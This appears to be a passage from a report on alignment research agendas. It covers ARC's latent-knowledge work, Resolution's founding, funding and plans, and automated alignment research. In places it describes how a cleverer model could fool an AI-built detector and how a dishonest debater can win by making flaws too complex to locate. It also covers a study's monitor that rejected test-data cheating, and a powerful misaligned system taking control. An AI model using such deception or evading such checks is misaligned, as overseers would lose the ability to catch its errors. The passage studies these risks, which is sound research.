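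A random network, however, has no knowledge to elicit, so entrants can improve their scores for years without learning anything about how a model represents a stolen diamond. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires a way to recognise one. ARC imagines a detector built from other AI models, concedes that a cleverer model could fool it, and leaves that problem mostly outside its work on sampling. A perfect estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm would not help if hacked cameras fooled the detector. ARC has also thought little recently about what to align a model to, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

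The case for postponement is strongest for rare failures that people can recognise when they see them. For these failures, ARC has a precise problem, results for random networks, and a clear next test in the 432-weight model. The original agenda was meant for cases that people can't judge, and ARC's plans for those were less definite in 2026 than in 2022.

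## Staff, money and automated research in 2026

By 2026 the four agendas had attracted very different numbers of people, and only singular learning theory had helped to produce a large organisation.

| Agenda | Who | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Timaeus | 4 | October 2023 |
| Singular learning theory | Timaeus | 8, with 4 more FTE advertised | Early 2025 |
| Singular learning theory and several other areas | Resolution | Nearly 30 | August 2026 |
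| Singular learning theory and several other areas | Resolution | 40–80 FTE planned | Mid-2028 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Unknown | 2026 |
| Shard theory and activation steering | Turner's trainees and many unconnected groups | Unknown | 2026 |
| Natural latents | Wentworth and Lorell | 2 people, FTE unknown | 2025 |

These figures are hard to compare. Activation steering spread to universities and companies with no connection to Turner, so a staff count would mean little. ARC's staff count leaves out the outsiders who contributed to its programme by entering its contest. ARC's founder was also away from 2024 to 2026, as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. His main job is now to lead ARC, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

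### From Timaeus to Resolution

None of the four posts that Timaeus advertised for April 2025 required in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory, so newcomers to the field could apply. Timaeus wanted one research lead, two research scientists and one research engineer, at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. The lead needed a doctorate or similar experience and a record of running research projects. The scientists needed a strong mathematical background but only a bachelor's degree. The engineer would scale experiments up to models with around 100 billion weights.

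In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who had held the same post at UK AISI. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution, because a startup that verifies software had launched as Sequent a month before them. Resolution's *We're changing our name* explains that "resolution" is both a method of generating proofs in logic and, in geometry, the rewriting of a singular shape in a form that is easier to analyse.

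At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years. It soon passed the funding target. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the philanthropic funder promised $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on Resolution's computing needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* carried an advertisement for a chief operating officer and put the staff at nearly 30. A later notice on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* offered $198,000 for an operations job and mentioned growing to more than 60 staff in six months.

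Some of this growth came from combining existing groups. Timaeus merged into Resolution, and a team working on agent foundations (the theory of what goals and decisions are) also joined. The headcount of 30 therefore includes researchers who were already in the field, and some of them may not work on singular learning theory.

### Sixty grants from 800 applications

Before Resolution, UK AISI's alignment researchers tried to enlarge the field by funding other people's work. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) launched a fund of over £15 million that July. UK AISI later put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and by 2026 the usual figure was £30 million. The project offers grants of up to £1 million, and occasionally more.

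Its first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, fewer than 8 percent of applicants. The number of applications suggests that many researchers would work on alignment if they had funding.

That is weaker evidence about conceptual agendas. The fund covers fields from cognitive science to learning theory, and UK AISI judged proposals partly on whether they were feasible and actionable. A group still working out its definitions would struggle to write such a proposal. OpenAI did say it wanted its money to support conceptual approaches that people could pursue outside the leading AI companies. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said the fund had been a bet on building up the field, whereas Resolution relies more on automation.

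### Small teams in a large organisation

If theoretical work is mostly serial, as Soares argued, 80 people won't finish it much sooner than four. Resolution plans to deal with this by spreading them across several problems. A handful of research directors, reporting to Irving, will each run an area and have wide freedom over its direction, culture and hiring. The areas he listed for 80,000 Hours were learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and "personas", which are groups of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour. He thought a few people could be enough for an area.

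Resolution gives several reasons for keeping these teams in one organisation. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six exchanges. People in the same building can notice sooner when one group has half of an answer that another needs. For example, someone might prove that honesty is the best strategy in a training game between two AI systems. The proof is of little use if gradient descent never reaches that strategy, and learning theorists are most likely to know whether it does. Work on heuristic arguments has also produced conjectures that complexity theorists might settle.

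Resolution also has practical reasons for being one large organisation. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with anyone whose security is poor, and a group of five can't afford good security. Resolution plans no large training runs of its own, but running many automated researchers is also expensive, and it expects one large organisation to raise the money more easily than several small ones.

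Resolution also expects to do some harm to other alignment groups. The field has too few experienced people to lead new organisations, and Resolution may hire those who would otherwise have led one. It doesn't plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring, so a larger share of the field's money could go to a group that trains nobody. The lack of training matters because conceptual researchers seem to acquire their judgement through years of practice. Resolution wants the field to create posts for young researchers with their own agendas, and its grant includes a small budget for funding others. One of its founders also mentors at MATS, but MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes work on headhunting, incentives and research operations, which may produce good managers but not new theorists.

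### Where the next money might come from

The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to its models. They stayed outside partly because they might find that alignment is very hard and need to say so loudly. They also thought that safety teams at the companies had come to focus on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. In *Import AI 461*, Clark saw the same value in their independence, though he co-founded Anthropic.

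Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its original target, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned stock market listing as sources of new philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of money depends on two such listings. Resolution's only funder at first is Coefficient Giving, so there is no conflict of interest yet. But an organisation that stayed independent in order to criticise AI companies could come to rely on donors whose wealth depends on those companies' share prices.

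### Proofs and experiments as filters

Resolution expects AI systems to do much of the research, and argues that theory makes this easier. Irving's reason is that a proof gives an AI system a clear signal of success. The system can make thousands of attempts, and a computer can check a formal proof with no expert needed to judge whether it looks promising. Current models are better at tasks with such a signal than at tasks that call for judgement.

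As Irving envisions it, a researcher proposes a definition, such as a simple model of an AI that learns partly from its own output. AI systems then suggest theorems about it, look for proofs and counterexamples, and run small numerical experiments. The researcher sees where the definition fails and changes it. The researcher still has to wait for the results of one change before making the next, but the wait might shrink from months to days. This would give theorists something like the simulator in Epoch AI's factory example.

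Experiments provide another check. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems produce 100 research ideas, of which 10 are sound. A mathematical check accepts 90 percent of the sound ideas and 10 percent of the others, leaving 9 sound and 9 unsound. Testing those 18 with equally accurate experiments, whose errors are unrelated to the first check's, would leave about 8 sound ideas and 1 unsound one. This is why Resolution wants both kinds of check. Its theorems will describe much simplified situations, so it would test even a formally proven result by experiment.

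The calculation fails if proofs and experiments miss the same mistakes. In the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge, for example, someone might define an honest reporter as one whose answers people would accept after watching the footage. A proof could show that training produces such a reporter, and an experiment could confirm that people accept its answers. The human simulator would then pass both checks, because the error is in the definition.

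Resolution concedes that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are worse at it than the best human researchers. It isn't confident that automation will work in time. Some of the people who joined also have doubts. One writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it isn't clear how much AI will speed up their research. The writer had worried that Resolution might help make AI more capable, but expects it to use existing capabilities without improving them.

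### Mistakes that nobody can point to

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated researchers can be dangerous when their work is hard for people to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets errors through. Resolution's founders cite it as an argument against their own plan, and Irving describes it as work he helped to publish.

An older experiment shows how a reviewer can miss an error even with help. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems, one arguing for the truth and the other for a falsehood, in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several ways for the dishonest debater to win, but one remained. The dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that neither debater knew where the flaw was. The honest debater could only say that something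 seemed wrong, and the other could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other methods of using AI to supervise AI could have the same weakness.

He also thinks that such errors do more damage in alignment than in capabilities research, even if they are equally common in both. DeepMind's engineers once trained a version of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, that seemed superhuman when it played against itself but then lost badly to a person. They noticed and fixed the program, which then won. A mistake in capabilities research usually leaves a weak system, which people can see and repair. If a mistake in alignment leaves a powerful system that takes control, researchers can't repair it or learn from the mistake.

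In *The Curve Bends You*, the blogger thezvi rejects the whole approach, arguing that alignment is among the hardest things for even a well-intentioned AI to get right, and that its mistakes would grow as each system helped build the next. Yudkowsky, also doubtful, said in an August 2026 debate with Irving that he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond today's institutions (transcribed by gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*). Irving strongly disagreed.

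Wentworth accepts that he will have to hand some work to AI if little time remains. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he and Lorell expect human understanding to be the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. They therefore plan to keep working on foundations themselves until very late.

Resolution partly shares this view, because it wants to organise its automated research around the judgement of experienced people, but it disagrees about how much understanding is still missing. Irving thinks few strong mathematicians have tried the problem, so a good definition might take only six months or a year to find. He agrees that the field's prospects would be poor if it needed decades of deep theory. Wentworth and Lorell have worked on abstraction for years and are still looking for the next piece of theory, which is some evidence against quick answers. But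 the progress of two people on one problem doesn't show how fast a larger group would solve several others.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

The best published results in automated alignment research come from problems where people had already agreed how to measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

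For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the fault. A monitoring model rejected methods that used the test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

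The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The researchers combined the test scores using the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.6 but an overall score of zero, while one that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.5. This discouraged the agents from raising their score on one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

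The top method for each fault also improved the model on a test that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

The team compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, and the people earned $150 an hour.

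Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. For three of the faults, every human idea either failed to improve the score or damaged the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

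A fairer test compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that experienced researchers added little to the choice of method. But people had already supplied most of the judgement the work needed by choosing the faults, selecting the tests and deciding what would count as cheating. Chen and colleagues say they picked these problems because they are measurable, and give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that isn't.

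### Starting with what can be measured

Some researchers, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025, have argued that alignment work should usually start with a task that has a measurable proxy, a result that stands in for the goal people really care about. On this view, a theory can still suggest methods, but researchers should credit it only if those methods improve the result.

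The history of the four agendas gives this view some support. AxBench quickly showed where steering fell short of prompting, while Wentworth and Lorell could not use their image editor to tell a bad theory from a bad method. A measurable task also lets outsiders contribute without first agreeing on the theory.

The proxy can also be wrong. Turner and Kurzeja found that one of their promising results on Gemini came from a test whose labels were reversed. Irving gives an example from DeepMind's Sparrow project, in about 2022, in which good behaviour on one kind of task did not predict behaviour on another. The team had trained a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions, but when they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

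Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing the measure is often the hardest part of experimental research and has more in common with conceptual work. He thinks AI agents may soon run most experiments, while people still have to decide what the experiments should measure. If so, research that starts from a proxy still needs theorists and gives them a more definite job.

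Supporters of measurable tasks count a method as successful if its improvement holds up on tests and models that weren't used to develop it. Chen and colleagues already have examples, at least for small models and familiar faults. Resolution wants a reason to expect good behaviour in situations that nobody can test beforehand. Irving would count it as a success to show, in a simplified theory and then in small experiments, that one training method overcomes a known obstacle and another fails. An AI company could then try the better one. He would also celebrate proof that an obstacle is real, as complexity theorists celebrate results showing why certain approaches can't settle P versus NP, their most famous problem.

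Wentworth and Lorell would want to find the concepts an AI uses and know that the same method will work on later systems. A higher score wouldn't satisfy them unless they also understood what caused it. That makes their progress much harder for outsiders to judge and their work harder to automate.
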